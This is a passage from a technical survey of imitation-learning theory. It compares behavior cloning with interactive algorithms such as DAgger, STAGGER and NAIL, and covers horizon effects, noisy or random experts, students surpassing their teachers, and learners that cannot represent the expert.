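With a shared policy and dense rewards, no algorithm can improve on order $H/n$ in general, even if it can query the expert. The proof uses a two-state, two-action version of the earlier problem in which no action changes the state. Nearly all episodes start in a common state with no reward. The rest start in a rare state, where the expert always takes the same action and earns one unit per step. The two possible experts differ only in the action they take in the rare state.

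For a simple version of the calculation, let the rare state have probability $1/n$. With probability about 37%, none of the $n$ training episodes starts there. The learner then has to guess, and for at least one of the two experts it guesses wrong at least half the time. Its average loss on that problem is at least about

$$\frac{1}{n} \times 0.37 \times \frac{H}{2} \;\approx\; 0.18\,\frac{H}{n}.$$

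Querying the expert doesn't help, because the learner cannot reach the rare state by acting. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either. This is true even though a wrong action loses at most the reward for that step, which makes $\mu$ only 1.

Behavior cloning nearly matches this. When it chooses between two deterministic policies, it can pick the wrong one only if no recording contains a state where the two disagree. Its average loss on any problem is therefore at most $Rq(1-q)^n$, which never exceeds about $0.37R/n$.

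So no interactive algorithm beats behavior cloning by more than a constant factor on every policy class, although one may still do so on particular classes. Foster and colleagues analyze a version of DAgger that uses the log loss. Writing $\Pi_t$ for the set of rules available at step $t$, they bound its loss by order

$$\frac{\mu}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log|\Pi_t|,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. If each step has its own independent rule, the sum equals $\log|\Pi|$, and the bound improves on behavior cloning by replacing $R$ with $\mu$. This agrees with the tabular results for recoverable problems. If the steps share one rule, every term in the sum is about as large as $\log|\Pi|$, and the bound becomes $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$. With dense rewards, this beats behavior cloning only if $\mu$ is well below 1. Since nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, Foster and colleagues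 consider this the more important case, though they caution that practical learners may also gain from interaction in ways their assumptions leave out.

### Looking for a revealing state

Foster and colleagues also show how much a cleverer interactive learner can gain on a particular problem. They add a third state and a third action to the example above. The new action leads from the common state to the new state, where the two possible experts choose different actions. Neither expert takes the new action, so the new state never appears in the recordings.

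A learner that can query the expert takes the new action in the first episode that starts in the common state and asks what the expert would do next. The answer shows which of the two experts the learner is learning from. After at most a handful of episodes, the learner can copy the expert perfectly, whatever the reward. A learner without interaction still loses order $H/n$.

The standard form of DAgger loses the same amount. It acts according to policies in $\Pi$, neither of which takes the new action, so it never reaches the state where a question would help. To benefit, an algorithm must choose which states to visit based on what it could learn there. The example is admittedly somewhat contrived. Real tasks rarely have a state where one answer gives the learner all the information it needs, but a learner can often ask an experienced teacher about a hypothetical case that would never come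 up in a demonstration.

### Paying for labels instead of episodes

In the lower bound of order $H/n$, $n$ is the number of episodes. If an expert charges for each answer, an interactive learner can save money by asking fewer questions in each episode. Li and Zhang do this with STAGGER, the variant of DAgger that asks about one randomly chosen state per episode.

STAGGER updates its policy after every answer. Li and Zhang show that its error rates on its own states, added up over all $m$ answers, come to no more than $\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its average error rate is therefore at most this number divided by $m$. An episode has $H$ decisions, and each wrong one costs at most $\mu$, so

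$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

An algorithm that has the expert label a whole episode gets $H$ labels before it can change its policy, and many of them may be redundant. In the two-state problem, all $H$ labels are the same. STAGGER still needs about as many episodes there as behavior cloning, because it must wait for the rare state to appear, but it requests only one label per episode. Its guarantee therefore does not contradict the lower bound.

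In the example with 100 states, 10,000 recordings contain 500,000 decisions. If $\mu = 4$, the guarantee for STAGGER with that many labels is 0.03 units, compared with 0.36 for behavior cloning with the sharper constant. If an interactive label costs five times as much as a recorded decision, the same budget buys 100,000 labels, and STAGGER's guarantee is 0.15 units. The two guarantees are about equal when an interactive label costs $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded decision, which is 12.5 times here. Li and Zhang treat acting in the environment as free, although STAGGER would have to run 100,000 episodes to collect those 100,000 labels.

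In the robot experiments described earlier, STAGGER gained less on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper, than on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. On Walker2D, the results suggested that STAGGER had an advantage even if an interactive label cost three times as much.

### Combining recordings with a few questions

Many projects already have recorded demonstrations before they start querying the expert. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER with those that remain. They give an example in which this works far better than using demonstrations or queries alone.

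In one example, a car drives along the edge of a cliff, where any mistake is fatal. Occasionally the correct action takes the car onto a safe slope, and another correct action brings it back. A wrong action on the slope puts the car in a rest area. The expert would know how to leave but never goes there, and there are too many possible actions for the learner to guess the right one.

Behavior cloning quickly learns how to act at the edge but gets stuck in the rest area unless the recordings cover most of the slope, which the expert rarely visits. STAGGER starts without recordings and keeps going over the cliff, so it learns how to act at the edge very slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns this from the recordings. When it then makes a mistake on the slope and ends up in the rest area, it asks the expert for the way out. Li and Zhang prove that WARM-STAGGER can match the expert with order $|S|/H$ recordings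 (up to logarithms) and a constant number of questions. In the same environment, behavior cloning still loses a constant fraction of the reward after order $|S|$ recordings, as does STAGGER after order $H|S|$ questions.

The simulated version had 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode, with results averaged over 200 runs. Given 800 recorded decisions, or eight episodes, WARM-STAGGER needed far fewer labels than either of the other methods. With only 200 decisions, it had to learn many of the edge states by first falling off the edge. Behavior cloning improved slowly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope.

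On the robot tasks the advantage was smaller. When all labels cost the same, WARM-STAGGER roughly matched STAGGER and did better on Ant. When interactive labels cost twice as much, a suitable mix of recordings and interactive labels did best overall. The total budgets were only 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two tasks. Since an episode has 1,000 steps, behavior cloning learned from part of one recording or little more than one, while STAGGER's labels came from hundreds of different episodes. The comparison therefore probably favors interaction more than it would with dozens of recordings.

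### Testing the effect of the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction in four environments by training learners on episodes of different lengths. Each learner was a neural network with the same architecture as the expert's, so it could in principle represent the expert, but it started from new random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward was about 1 per episode at every horizon. On this scale, the new bound predicts a loss that stays constant as $H$ grows, if the task gets no harder to learn. A loss that grew as $H^2$ before scaling would grow in proportion to $H$ after it.

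| Environment | Task | Expert | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Make a simulated two-legged figure walk, using six continuous controls | Small network trained by reinforcement learning | Little or none |
| Beamrider | Play an Atari game from screen images, with nine possible actions | Existing network trained by reinforcement learning | Loss falls |
| Car | Change lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Network trained on 20,000 optimal episodes | Loss rises slightly |
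| Dyck | Close a sequence of three kinds of brackets in the right order | Small language model | Loss rises |

In Walker2d and Beamrider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps. The expert's policy stayed the same, so longer episodes did not require the learner to represent a more complicated policy. A loss proportional to $H$ would have grown tenfold over this range unless it reached its maximum first, but no such growth occurred. Performance in Beamrider even improved, and Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer episodes contain more decisions to learn from. Their worst-case bounds allow for this, since they show only that extra steps may not help.

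In Dyck, the learner continues a partial string such as "([" and receives a reward of 1 if the finished string is valid. The experimenters trained a new expert for each horizon, on prefixes that needed exactly $H$ more symbols. The loss does not stay flat here, even though the network shares its weights across steps, because a longer string can have more open brackets to keep track of and the network has to represent a more complicated rule. In the theory, the policy class therefore has to grow with $H$, and the Hellinger distance after a given number of recordings grows with it.

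To check this explanation, Foster and colleagues multiplied together the norms of the expert network's weight matrices, which gives a rough measure of how complex a function the network computes. The logarithm of this product rose clearly with $H$ for Dyck and much less for Car, in line with the size of the effect on the loss. This supports the explanation, though the measure is indirect and only two environments were compared. The result also shows the limits of the phrase "independent of the horizon" for language models, where longer outputs often go with harder tasks.

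The flat curves are weaker evidence for the log loss itself. In Walker2d and Car, training with the squared error worked about as well as training with the log loss, though in Beamrider the squared error failed to train at all, possibly for numerical reasons. A curve could also be flat because small mistakes in that task rarely lead to large ones. The experiments show that quadratic growth is not inevitable in practice, but they were not designed to find the cases where it occurs.

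Walker2d does not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. The expert always takes the mean action of its Gaussian policy, and a learner that samples from a Gaussian over continuous actions has zero probability of choosing exactly the same one. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), which cites the bound of $H\log|\Pi|/n$ as a reference point for its results, notes that neither the 0-1 loss nor the log loss is enough to copy a deterministic expert in continuous, deterministic environments.

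Foster and colleagues also tested whether a learner could judge its own progress without acting. Over one training run in Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps, the log loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the reward the policy earned. With the squared error, policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards, although an estimate of the Hellinger distance still ranked them well. If the log-loss result held generally, a no-interaction learner could use its held-out log loss to decide when to stop training. However, the robotics survey *Physical AI* notes that human demonstrations contain errors and differences in operators' styles, and it recommends running the policy on the full task as well as checking its validation loss. The Walker2d recordings came from a single network that never varied its behavior, which is about the easiest case for predicting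 reward from held-out loss.

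## Experts who act randomly or make mistakes

The linear guarantee in the previous section requires a deterministic expert, but real experts vary. A driver leaves a different gap to the same parked van every day, and a language model acting as a teacher usually samples its words at random. The number of recordings a learner needs then depends on its target. Matching the reward the expert actually earns, randomness included, takes more recordings than with a deterministic expert, while matching what the expert would have earned without its mistakes can take more than anyone could collect.

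### Randomness as part of the policy

Suppose an expert picks between two routes by tossing a coin. If both routes earn the same, a learner that gets the proportions slightly wrong loses nothing. If one earns far more, the proportions matter a great deal. Foster and colleagues capture this with the expert's variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\big(V_t^*(s_t) - Q_t^*(s_t, a_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

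where $V_t^*$ and $Q_t^*$ are the expected remaining rewards defined earlier. Each term compares the action the expert happened to take with the expert's average in that state. The sum is the part of the variation in total reward that comes from the expert's own choices and not from the environment. It is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for one that randomizes only among equally good actions. It never exceeds $R^2$.

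If the expert tosses a fair coin at every step of a 100-step episode and earns one unit for each head, each step contributes 1/4 to $\sigma^2$, for a total of 25. If instead a single toss at the start decides whether the expert earns one unit at every step or nothing at all, $\sigma^2$ is $50^2 = 2{,}500$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, behavior cloning with the log loss then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R \log n \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

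If $\sigma^2 = 0$, only the second term remains, which is the deterministic guarantee with an extra $\log n$. Otherwise the first term dominates once $n$ is large, and it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first term is ten times larger for the single toss than for the hundred separate ones. In the worst case with dense rewards, it is of order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* cites the result in this form.

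The proof sums the differences $V_t^* - Q_t^*$ along an episode. This sum has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ when the expert acts, and its mean is exactly the suboptimality when the learner acts. If the two distributions over episodes are a small Hellinger distance $D_H$ apart, the two means can differ by about $\sigma D_H$. Maximum likelihood makes $D_H^2$ of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. The second term of the bound accounts for rare episodes in which the sum is unusually large.

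Long episodes don't always produce a large variance. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than $\tilde\mu$ in either direction, compared with the expert's average in that state, then $\sigma^2 \le \tilde\mu^2 H$. This condition resembles recoverability, but it also limits how much *better* than the expert an action can be. The upper limit matters because a random expert earns part of its reward by sometimes taking the better action, so a learner that takes it less often earns less. With $\tilde\mu$ fixed, the number of episodes needed to reach a given loss grows only linearly with $H$.

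### Two candidates can be enough to make it hard

Foster and colleagues also prove that the first term is unavoidable. For every algorithm, there is a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies on which the loss is at least of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ with probability at least 1/8.

In a simple problem, the expert's first action, left or right, leads to one of two states, where the episode then stays. Only one of these states earns a reward, of one unit per step. The expert is one of two candidates, who go left 55% and 45% of the time. With 100 recordings, choosing the candidate that favors the more common action gives the wrong one in about 16% of datasets. The learner then goes left 10 percentage points too often or too rarely. Over an episode of 100 steps, it loses or gains about 10 units of reward on average, depending on which state is rewarded, which the learner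 never sees.

With more recordings the learner could tell these two candidates apart, but the same difficulty returns for candidates that are closer together, at a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The loss is then of order $H/\sqrt{n}$. Getting it below one unit takes order $H^2$ episodes, compared with order $H$ for a deterministic expert and a shared policy class of fixed size. (Keeping the loss to a fixed *share* of the maximum reward takes a number of episodes that does not depend on $H$ in either case.)

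The lower bound also applies to learners that query the expert, because the expert answers with a single action sampled from the same distribution as the demonstrations. If the expert reported its action probabilities instead, as in the active setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner would need only one answer.

This lower bound is consistent with the guarantee for MIMIC-EMP, which falls almost like $1/N$ for random experts in the tabular case, because that guarantee covers only the average over datasets. A copying learner's losses and gains cancel in that average, as in the earlier coin example. The lower bound applies to a single dataset, which is all that a learner normally has. Foster and colleagues suspect that even the average rate is specific to the tabular case, where a learner can estimate every action probability without bias, and does not extend to general policy classes.

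### Many correct answers

Randomness is often harmless. A math problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and it hardly matters which one a demonstrator happens to produce. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat a whole answer as one action and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible expected reward. With $m$ demonstrations, the loss of maximum likelihood is at most of order

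$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\Pi|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A demonstrator who is always correct has $\Delta = 0$, and the slow term disappears however varied the answers are. If 4% of the demonstrations are wrong, the slow term is a fifth of what it would be with $\Delta = 1$.

To include the demonstrator's policy, the class $\Pi$ has to describe personal habits down to word choice and punctuation, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ large. Joshi and colleagues instead propose a class $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, which act as candidate marking schemes. Maximum likelihood can fail badly in this setting. Suppose scheme A accepts a demonstrator's favorite answer and 100 others, and scheme B accepts the same favorite and 99 different ones. For each scheme, the learner has a policy that picks uniformly among the accepted answers. If the demonstrator always gives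 the favorite, B's policy assigns it probability 1/100 and A's assigns it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects B no matter how many demonstrations there are. If A is the true scheme, the learner is right only 1% of the time.

Their own algorithm gives every scheme a weight and chooses the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the schemes that reject the demonstrated answer. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer. The total weight never rises, while each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, even though it is never told which answers were mistakes. In the example, it gives the favorite from the first question, because both schemes accept the favorite and only one accepts any other answer.

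### Recordings of an expert who slips

In all of this, the target was the expert as recorded. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* sets a harder target. A clean expert $\pi^*$ would earn a good reward, but the learner sees only a corrupted version,

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, with probability $\eta$, an action drawn from the noise distribution $\nu$ replaces the expert's own. The replacement is the action actually taken, so it also affects the states that follow. The learner must match the reward the expert would earn without noise. In the main results, the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$, which is a generous assumption. It can therefore compute the noisy version of every candidate policy, find the version that best fits the demonstrations, and follow the corresponding noise-free policy.

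The noisy versions match at the usual rate, but the clean ones may still be far apart. For a deterministic expert and deterministic candidates, the squared Hellinger distance between the clean policies is at most of order

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)} \, \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The exponent can be explained with a task in which any wrong action leads to a dead end, where the expert's behavior reveals nothing. The learner already knows the right action at every step except the last, where it has two candidates. One demonstration by an expert who makes no mistakes would show which is right. A noisy expert reaches the last step only if it has made no mistakes so far, which has probability $(1-\eta)^{H-1}$, and it may still choose the wrong action there. The learner makes no mistakes before the last step, so it reaches that step in every episode, and a wrong guess there may lose the entire reward.

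For $H = 100$ the factor grows as follows. The middle column assumes that a corrupted action is always a wrong one.

| Noise per step, $\eta$ | Recordings without a slip | Factor $(1-\eta)^{-102}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 190 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 46,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000002% | 8 billion |

Noise is fairly harmless as long as an episode contains about one slip or fewer. Beyond that, the paper proves that the error of any learner without interaction grows exponentially in the worst case, even if the expert is deterministic and the noise is known. If the expert acts randomly even before noise is added, the bound above needs a further condition: the noise must not favor any action much more than the policies that use that action do. Without this condition, the error also falls more slowly as data is added.

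The construction depends on slips that ruin the rest of the recording. An expert who recovers from a slip still provides useful examples afterward, so the table describes the worst case rather than a typical driver.

### Asking the same noisy expert

If the learner acts instead, and the noisy expert labels each state it reaches, the expert still gives a wrong label with probability $\eta$, but that label does not affect which state comes next. For deterministic policies, the squared distance between the clean policies is then at most of order $1/(1-\eta)^2$ times the distance between the noisy labels, measured on the learner's own states. With $\eta = 0.2$, this factor is about 1.6 at any horizon.

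The learner still has to make the distance between the labels small. The NAIL algorithm does this by keeping a weight for every policy in $\Pi$. In each round it runs a weighted mixture of the policies, collects the noisy expert's labels, and raises the weight of policies whose noisy versions made those labels likely. To reach a squared distance of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2\big)$ rounds, whether or not the clean expert is deterministic. A lower bound shows that, in general, the number of rounds must grow at least linearly with $H$.

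If the learner does not know the noise, it may be unable to tell the expert's mistakes from its intended behavior. The paper solves this problem for deterministic experts under two assumptions: the noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$, and $\eta$ is at most some $\alpha$ with $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$. The expert's intended action is then always its most likely answer. A greedy variant of NAIL, which always takes the action with the highest probability, needs only on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\big(\varepsilon(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\big)$ rounds.

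The next table gives the three requirements for $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, as multiples of $\log|\Pi|$ with all constants set to 1. In the last row, $\alpha$ equals $\eta$.

| Learner | $\eta = 0.05$ | $\eta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only, deterministic expert, known noise | 1,900 | 77 billion |
| Queries, any expert, known noise | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Queries, deterministic expert, unknown noise | 11 | 16 |

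When noise is low, the general guarantee for queries is worse than the one for recordings, partly because it has to cover experts who act randomly. Queries have a very large advantage when noise is high or the expert is deterministic. These results assume that the noise is drawn independently at each query. Asking again would not help if the expert had a fixed misconception, because the expert would repeat it each time.

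### Noisy teachers in practice

The same paper tests these ideas on two tasks. In the first, a small transformer adds 31 numbers between 0 and 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and writes down each running total. The clean teacher is essentially perfect. The noisy teacher has a 0.2 probability of replacing each total with a random digit, and after its first wrong total, everything it writes is random. About 0.29% of its solutions, or some 9,000 of the 3 million used for training, contain no error.

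The experiment compared behavior cloning with four kinds of on-policy distillation. Two sampled the student's text at random during training, and two generated it greedily, as the theory suggests. Within each pair, one method minimized the forward KL divergence (from teacher to student) and the other minimized the reverse KL divergence. Each method ran with three random seeds.

With the clean teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest, in line with the theory for clean experts. With the noisy teacher, both greedy methods reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and both sampling methods learned nothing useful. Sampling fails here because the teacher's feedback also becomes random once the *student's* text contains an error, and a student that samples keeps making errors by chance. In further runs with 3 to 31 numbers and noise from 0 to 0.2, the greedy methods were stable in almost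 all cases. Behavior cloning got worse as sequences grew longer and noisier, though a little noise sometimes sped it up, perhaps by showing it a wider range of situations.

The researchers designed this noise to be as destructive as the theory allows, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. The second task, grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, is closer to ordinary use. The teacher is a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student is one with 270 million. Here the noise comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. Higher values make unlikely words more likely, and values near 0 make the model almost always choose the most likely word, which is called greedy choice. The teacher solves 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and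 none at temperature 4, where its text often dissolves into random characters. The student solves 9.09% before it learns from the teacher.

After training on 400,000 prompts with the temperature-1 teacher, the forward-KL methods reached about 40%, and all four interactive methods clearly beat behavior cloning. The student's smaller size may explain part of that gap. With the temperature-4 teacher, behavior cloning fell below the student's starting score of 9.09%, and the sampling methods failed too. The greedy reverse-KL method still improved on the starting score. The paper's main text describes it as the only success, but according to the appendix, the greedy forward-KL method also passed the starting score.

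A teacher with a score of zero can still teach, because raising the temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order, so the best next word remains the most likely one. The reverse-KL methods also used the teacher's probabilities directly, whereas the forward-KL methods used only one sampled word at a time. This extra information may explain part of the difference between them.

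### Surpassing the demonstrator

In the addition task, the best students were far more accurate than their teacher. A student that fits the noisy labels exactly gives the correct digit a probability of about 83% and each wrong digit about 3%, so it makes no mistakes if it always picks the most likely digit. A student can also outperform its teacher in this way without any interaction.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out in *Transcendence* when this happens for a pool of experts. They assume that each training example comes from a randomly chosen expert, that all experts face the same inputs, and that the learner has unlimited data. A learner that samples at temperature 1 then reproduces the mixture of all the experts, so its expected reward is their average and cannot exceed the best expert's. At a low temperature, it picks the most common answer, as in a vote.

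Choosing the experts' most common answer removes their errors if those errors are scattered. Suppose five experts answer questions with ten options each. Each expert knows a different fifth of the material and guesses on the rest, so each gets 28% right overall. In the mixture of their answers, the correct answer to any question has probability 28% and each wrong answer 8%. A learner that samples from this mixture at temperature 1 scores 28%, while one that always chooses the most common answer scores 100%. But choosing the most common answer amplifies shared errors, so if 60% of the experts hold the same misconception, the learner repeats it every time.

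Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using 50-million-parameter transformers trained on Lichess games. The first model's training data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The models predicted the text of game records and were not given the board position or explicit rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

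Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players blunder at different moments and in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves less for a vote to correct. Their measurements of move variety support this, though they cover only common positions. Most positions in the middle of a game occur just once in the data, so any vote there has to combine moves from similar positions that the network treats alike.

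Later work identifies ways for a learner to outperform its experts that do not depend on scattered errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. They first reproduced the voting effect. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, a model got over 80% right when it answered greedily and about 20% when it sampled at temperature 1.

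A model trained on text from several experts can beat every one of them, even without a low sampling temperature, if the experts write more often about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right in their own field and wrong in the other's, so each scores 50% on an even mix of questions. If 90% of the text about each field comes from its specialist, a model that samples from the mixture is right 90% of the time. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

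Questions that required combining facts from two experts, neither of whom knew both, were harder for the model. It got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Combining facts goes beyond removing errors, which Zhang and colleagues stress is all their chess result demonstrates.

This is consistent with the bounds on suboptimality. An upper bound on $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ limits how far the learner's reward can fall below the expert's, but not how far it can rise above it. When the demonstrations come from many people, $J(\pi^*)$ is the average reward of the pool, so a learner may exceed it without matching the best demonstrator.

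The bounds don't guarantee an improvement either, because they hold for every reward function. If a learner beats the expert under a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 per step, it falls short by the same amount under the reward $1 - r$, and the recordings are the same in both cases. A low temperature therefore relies on the extra assumption that common choices tend to be good. This is plausible for chess, because players of any strength are trying to win. The assumption could be wrong at the junction where the expert turned left in three recordings out of four. If only turning right earned a reward, a learner that always turned left would get nothing, while the expert would get the reward a quarter of the time.

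## Learners that cannot represent the expert

The guarantees for restricted policy classes have so far assumed realizability, meaning that the class contains the expert's policy. This is hard to believe when a language model with a few billion parameters learns from one with hundreds of billions, because the student may be unable to reproduce the teacher's behavior no matter how many demonstrations it sees. Theorists call this misspecification, and how much harm it does depends on how one measures the mismatch between student and teacher.

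Ross and Bagnell's three-state example shows the difference between measuring error per decision and measuring it over whole episodes. Suppose the learner's class contains only the flawed policy from that example, which is wrong on 0.1% of the expert's decisions but loses 10% of the reward in episodes of 100 steps. The fraction of reward lost is a hundred times the per-decision error rate, but it equals the fraction of episodes in which the learner departs from the expert.

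Rohatgi and colleagues use the whole-episode measure. They take the best student in the class as given and ask how much worse the learned policy is. In terms of the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ between distributions over episodes, they look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;+\; \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

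If $C$ is a constant, the learner eventually does about as well as its class allows, but if $C$ grows with the horizon $H$, the algorithm amplifies the mismatch between the class and the expert.

### Why log loss can pick the wrong student

Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the expert is deterministic, and the learner must choose between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 999 episodes out of 1,000. In the remaining episode, which might start with a prompt in an unfamiliar language, it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 1/10. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every episode.

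| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of departing from the expert during an episode | 0.1% | 18% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Average log loss per episode | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Policy A is closer to the expert by a factor of 95, but B has the lower log loss, so behavior cloning selects B even with unlimited recordings. Log loss adds up over the steps of an episode, so one badly predicted episode adds $100 \times \log 10$, or about 230, to A's loss. This is enough to make A's loss higher than B's, even though A's predictions are perfect everywhere else.

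Let $W$ be the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate policy's probability for it (10 in the example). Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for log loss, $C$ is of order $H \log W$, and that this growth is unavoidable. If A gave some expert action a probability of zero, a single recording with that action would rule A out, so $C$ is finite only if $W$ is bounded. Their bound also grows in proportion to $1/\delta$ if it must hold with probability $1-\delta$, because an unlucky dataset can contain too many of the rare episodes.

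Whether choosing B is a mistake again depends on the measure. For a deterministic expert, the average log loss equals the forward KL divergence (from expert to policy), and B is slightly better by that measure. Liu, Wei and Zimmert report in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) that Xu and colleagues have proved a constant approximation factor for standard next-token training under forward KL. The two results are compatible. But for an unknown reward between 0 and 1 per episode, the Hellinger distance is the more useful measure here, since A can lose at most 0.001 and B as much as 0.18.

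### What a better algorithm could achieve

An existing statistical method, the $\rho$-estimator, avoids the problem. It compares policies in pairs. If an episode is $x$ times as probable under policy $\pi$ as under a rival, then $\pi$ receives the score

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{x}}{1 + \sqrt{x}},$$

where lower is better. The score always lies between $-1$ and 1, so no single episode can dominate. In the example, A scores about $-0.05$ against B in ordinary episodes and almost 1 in the rare ones, which averages to $-0.049$. The algorithm picks the policy whose worst average score against any rival is lowest, so it picks A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this achieves a constant $C$ from recordings alone. In principle, then, a learner without interaction need not amplify its mismatch with the expert. But the method has to search for the strongest rival to each policy and compare probabilities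 of whole episodes, which makes it impractical for a large network.

They also propose two repairs to the log loss that need less computation. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the learner can mix a small share $\lambda$ of them into its own inside the logarithm. With $\lambda = 1/(H^2 n)$, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the learner's loss on a badly predicted action exceeds the teacher's by at most about 18. Without the mixing, the difference could be infinite. The second repair trains several policies on separate parts of the data and uses the $\rho$-estimator only to choose among them. This removes the dependence on $1/\delta$ with little downside. Neither repair removes the factor of $H$.

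No method that fits the policy one step at a time can remove this barrier in general. The proof covers any learner that chooses its rule for each step based on the expert's and its own rules up to that point, even if it knows the expert's policy exactly, so it also covers some interactive algorithms. However, the proof assumes a separate rule for every step, and the mismatch in its example is only $2^{-H}$. For $H = 100$ steps, that is about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the barrier affects learners in practice.

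Rohatgi and colleagues study whether a different algorithm could be both fast and accurate for simple language models, in which each token's probability is proportional to $e^{\langle \theta, \phi \rangle}$ with fixed features $\phi$ and learned weights $\theta$. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ below $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c > 0$. This bound grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with $C$ of order $\sqrt{H}$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduce $C$ to order $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens together, but the running time rises steeply with $K$. The hardness result does not apply to a learner that sees the teacher's probabilities, as many distilled models do.

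### Good answers that the expert rarely gives

Even a constant $C$ may be of little use if the best student is far from the expert. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, using 840 responses from each to competition math problems. The distributions of response length alone differed by 30% in total variation distance, and the frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but the scores differed by only 5.5 points. A guarantee based on distance could not have bounded the gap below 30 points, because it must also hold for rewards that depend on length or wording.

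A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still be able to earn the same reward with a different one. Zhang and colleagues prove that demonstrations can be a very poor guide to finding such a policy, even when each episode consists of a single decision.

In a small version of the construction, an expert answers ten equally likely questions. Each question has a correct direct answer and two longer answers, only one of which is correct. The expert gives the direct answer 99% of the time and the correct longer one 1% of the time. The student can give only longer answers, but it could still score 100%, as the expert does, if it learned which one is correct for each question.

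Out of 100 recordings, only one on average shows a longer answer. For any given question, the chance that no recording shows a longer answer to it is $0.999^{100}$, or 90%, and the student then has to guess. Its average score is about 55% with 100 recordings and 82% with 1,000, and it approaches 100% only with several thousand. A student that could give the direct answer would need only one recording of each question, and 100 recordings would almost certainly include them all.

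For the general result, let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives a response and the probability that the expert gives it (100 here). For every algorithm that learns from $N$ recordings, there is a problem on which the loss is at least of order

$$\min\left\{1, \; \frac{\kappa \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}.$$

If the class contains the expert's policy and the expert is optimal, the best student can be the expert itself, so $\kappa = 1$. Long episodes and compounding errors do not contribute to this loss.

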